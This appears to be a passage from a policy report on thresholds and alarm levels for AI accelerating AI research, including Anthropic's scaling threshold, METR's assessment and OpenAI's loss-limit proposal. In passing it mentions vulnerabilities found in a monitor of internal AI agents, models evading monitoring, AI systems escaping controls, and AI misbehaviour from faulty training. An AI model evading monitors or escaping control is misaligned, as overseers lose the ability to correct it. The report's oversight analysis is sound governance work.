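| 19 times a false alarm | 5% | 1.51 | 1.18 |

Acting on the central estimate is right only if a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed alarm is worse, the alarm should sound before the estimate reaches 2, and earlier still when the measurement is imprecise. A company that dislikes false alarms therefore has a good reason to measure more precisely.

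F also depends on the response. Repeating an analysis takes a few weeks of work, while stopping a training run could cost a company its lead. It makes sense to take cheap steps at a low probability and expensive ones only at a high probability, for example like this:

| Level | Starts when | Response | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 20% chance that the pace is 1.5 times the old one | Monthly readings, and a second team repeats the analysis | The chance is below 10% twice in a row |
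| Warning | 20% chance that the pace has doubled | Outside evaluators and the government see the internal data | The chance is below 10% twice in a row |
| Action | 50% chance that the pace has doubled | The company limits how much AI or computing power it uses for AI research | The same, and the company passes an outside test of how well it monitors its AI agents |

Ending a response should take stronger evidence than starting it, or noise will switch the alarm on and off. If the pace really had doubled, and the typical error is 0.3, an estimate would fall below about 1.6 by chance one time in ten. Two such estimates in a row would occur about one time in a hundred if their errors were independent. But successive estimates of a slope share most of their data, so a longer wait would be safer.

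For the top level, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss two possible limits in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. A compute cap restricts the share of computing power that a company spends on improving capabilities. A deployment lag makes the company wait until a model reaches a certain age before using it for AI research. They rate the two about equally, slightly preferring the cap, and would ideally combine the cap's immediate effect with the lag's longer-term benefits.

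A cap requires a definition of "improving capabilities", and companies would have an incentive to relabel their work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a deliberately broad definition, which would count some harmless work as capabilities research rather than miss work that speeds up progress. The lower rows of the first table rest on the same judgment that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

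AI companies have slowed down after incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, but that doesn't show they would do the same because a metric crossed a threshold. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

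### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
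2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold is numerical, but its wording leaves room for dispute. "Expects" means a forecast could be enough to meet it. "Fastest sustained rate" sets a higher bar than the average rate METR used for comparison. On Anthropic's capability index, progress rose from about 15 points a year to 29, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much had been 18 points a year, 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. "Plausibly" makes the second condition easier to meet, so even someone who thinks AI caused less than half of the acceleration might accept that it is met.

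In its public risk report of 14 August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which isn't quite what the policy measures. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have sped up the work by a factor of about 1.7. The public statement would then still be true, even though the policy's first condition would be met or nearly met.

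The private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

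METR's complaint seems fair. With a typical error of 0.3, an estimate of 1.97 means about a 46% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but readers could not tell that the true figure was almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. If a missed alarm is even a fifth worse than a false one, a 46% chance is enough to act on.

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high.

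In November, Cotra went further and concluded, based on METR's assessment and the wording of the policy, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

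By November, the dispute was about whether Anthropic had just crossed the threshold or was about to, and the evidence can't show which. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3, around a central estimate of 2, is an 80% range, the chance of a doubled pace is 50%, which is where the "action" level in the second table begins. METR's estimate that includes models from all developers is lower, at 1.4. With the same relative uncertainty, it gives a chance of about 14%, so only the "watch" level applies. Whoever writes the rule therefore also has to specify in advance which models to include.

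The second condition is harder to test, but Cotra's reasoning suggests a way. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. She estimates that if algorithms account for the whole acceleration, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. In a calculation like Tadepalli's, but with labour and computing power for experiments equally important, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

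In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treats the polls as very loose evidence, given how badly programmers judged their own speed in its first trial. But even a small randomised trial would easily detect a tenfold effect, if staff were willing to do some tasks without AI. If such a trial found a twofold effect, most of the acceleration would need another explanation.

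Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's threshold definitions went from simple statements to more detailed ones. More detail makes a threshold easier to check, but if a company rewords a threshold as its measurements approach it, outsiders can't tell whether the new wording delayed the alarm. The company could avoid this suspicion by reporting for a year whether it has crossed the threshold under both the old wording and the new.

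### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind count

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, a full generation of improvement takes only a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

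The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level requires AI to speed up AI progress substantially from its historical rate, but the framework doesn't specify by how much. The automation level requires AI that can fully replace any team of Google researchers working on AI, at a similar cost.

A doubled pace would therefore meet the first of Anthropic's conditions and fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold figure, and it might or might not count at Google DeepMind. The three companies could give different reports even if their acceleration were the same. A government that relied on their announcements might think Anthropic was furthest ahead when it only had the lowest numerical threshold, which would punish the company for being specific.

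The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the published safety information for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. In October, FutureSearch estimated about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of them by late 2027. That looks low, given that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect automated AI research sometime in 2027. But FutureSearch made its estimate before METR's November assessment, and a company with a vague threshold can decide when to report.

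### A common limit on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. It also reports that Pachocki places the next important range at 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks the necessary advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, or in about sixteen months at OpenAI's average rate since GPT-3.5. The companies could therefore have very little time to agree on a limit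 before one of them reached it.

One advantage of the proposal is that a limit ends when monitoring is good enough, instead of on a fixed date. But Pachocki has not said what the milestone would be, and companies may overestimate how well they monitor their systems. Bot Mutiny reports that a three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

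According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan supports shared limits but has three objections to basing them on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also points out that a company could make its model's loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Even a tokenizer change made for unrelated reasons could do this. If the change raised the loss by 3%, a model at 0.69 would score 0.71 and appear to be on the safe side of a 0.70 limit. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would close this loophole, but not the others.

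His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models learn by trial and reward, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The objection is weaker if companies already do as much reinforcement learning as they usefully can. But if they are held back by a shortage of computing power, a limit on pretraining would free some of it for more reinforcement learning.

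Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of the danger, but somewhat less precisely. A company computes loss with a fixed calculation on a fixed text, whereas Anthropic and METR found it very hard to estimate how much AI speeds up research.

Two days before Kaplan's reply, the AI Futures Project published *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, in which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged that a limit on loss would be good but less good than other ways to slow AI down. They note that Pachocki himself named four problems: results are hard to compare between companies, loss isn't tied to particular dangers, it doesn't reflect later training, and nobody knows how low it can go. They think the comparison problem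 is fairly easy to solve, because an outside body could prepare one set of texts for all the companies.

They are more worried about cheating. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require auditors who could read the training code and data, and who could briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. People might also disagree about what counts as cheating, for instance if a company stopped training its models to predict the next token and chose a different goal.

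Their other main concern is *overhang*, progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms. Someone could steal those algorithms, and when the limit ended or a company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into automated researchers.

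They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people time and companies could improve a first standard later. They see its omission of reinforcement learning as a gap, not a reason to reject it. This is a better reply to Kaplan's first objection than to his third, because a limit that moved companies towards more dangerous training could be worse than no limit. A limit that also covered capability after training would largely meet both objections. Pachocki's text refers to "other measurements", so he and Kaplan may not disagree much.

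### The companies hold the best data

All these thresholds depend on figures that only the companies have. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the company's internal data on existing models and its forecasts for a future one. METR could also date each model from when most employees gained access to it, which matters for models that the company never releases. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

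METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic decided what the public could read, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. These terms improved on some earlier ones. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything.

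Anthropic's reason for redacting has some merit, since details of what sped up its research could also speed up its rivals. In that case, publishing the evidence for an alarm would make the problem worse. But a company can use the same argument to hide something embarrassing, and the public can't tell the difference. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a problem for any evaluator who depends on an invitation.

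Outside review has still found real faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed that the risk was very low mainly because of evidence that appeared later. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", an error few readers of the report could have noticed.

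The next step is *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Several leading companies promised in September 2026 to host them. Anthropic plans to take evaluators from more than one organisation and give them access comparable to its own risk teams', so they can check safety practices, report incidents and follow its published measures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators test some of the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results.

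In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about audits too soon. Financial audits rely on settled accounting rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop such methods. Her objection applies less to measuring the speed of progress, because an auditor can confirm which models a company tested, when, and what they scored, even if experts still disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

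### What the White House dates would supply

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The American government set these deadlines to carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

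An auditor of internal controls could help an alarm system by confirming that a company took its readings on schedule, included all its models and followed its own rule when a reading was high. But neither the deadline for auditors nor the one for standards requires a company to measure its rate of progress, sets a common threshold, or requires anyone to publish a result. The auditors are also due a month before the standards they would presumably apply.

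The Accord could still become the place where companies agree on such measures. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that discussing loss limits would further the Accord's goal of shared safety standards. But when commitments are voluntary, a company that dislikes a reading can leave.

### Running a quarterly check

A government or an independent body could begin with a short list of figures that every company reports on the same four dates a year:

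- scores for all models, including unreleased ones, on a common set of tests, with the date when most staff gained access to each model
- pretraining loss per character on texts that the outside body keeps secret and replaces regularly
- the share of computing power spent on improving capabilities
- the share of research decisions and code changes made without a person

The body would rerun a sample of the tests itself, fit the trend in several ways chosen beforehand, and calculate the probability that progress had passed each threshold. It could publish the probabilities and alarm levels while keeping the companies' data confidential. It should also publish how much its results varied between methods, because a single figure would hide a difference like the one METR found, between 1.4 and 1.9.

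Computing power may be the easiest to audit, since every job leaves a record. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their work with details such as the user, chip type and model. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditors. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without a limit and 20% with one, a difference too large for an error of that size to hide.

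The work would not need a large staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. At that rate, assessing six companies every quarter would take about thirteen people, plus some to manage the data and run the tests. Later rounds should go faster because the methods and contacts would already exist. METR has also worked with several companies at once, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises.

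Some events should trigger a check before the next scheduled one. Good candidates are an internal model that scores far above the trend, a loss that crosses an agreed limit, an AI system that escapes its controls, and any change to a company's thresholds. The company would have to report the event within a few days, because outsiders might otherwise not learn of it for months. Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months, and the August edition was the first public disclosure of a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

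American securities law already follows a similar pattern. Listed companies file reports every quarter and disclose certain important events within four business days. Investors can sue over misleading statements, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Anthropic's statement that it might be about to cross its threshold came in a filing to investors. But securities rules protect investors, so they would not require a company to disclose an acceleration that was good for profits and dangerous for everyone else, unless it also mattered to the share price.

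A check with legal force would therefore need its own law, which should give the outside body a right to the data, protect employees who speak to it, and let it publish an alarm without the company's consent. The company could still ask it to withhold details that would help competitors. Until then, a legislature can demand documents in individual cases, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its evidence. That subpoena could show what happened in 2026, but subpoenas come after someone becomes suspicious. A quarterly check would also cover companies that nobody had thought to ask about.
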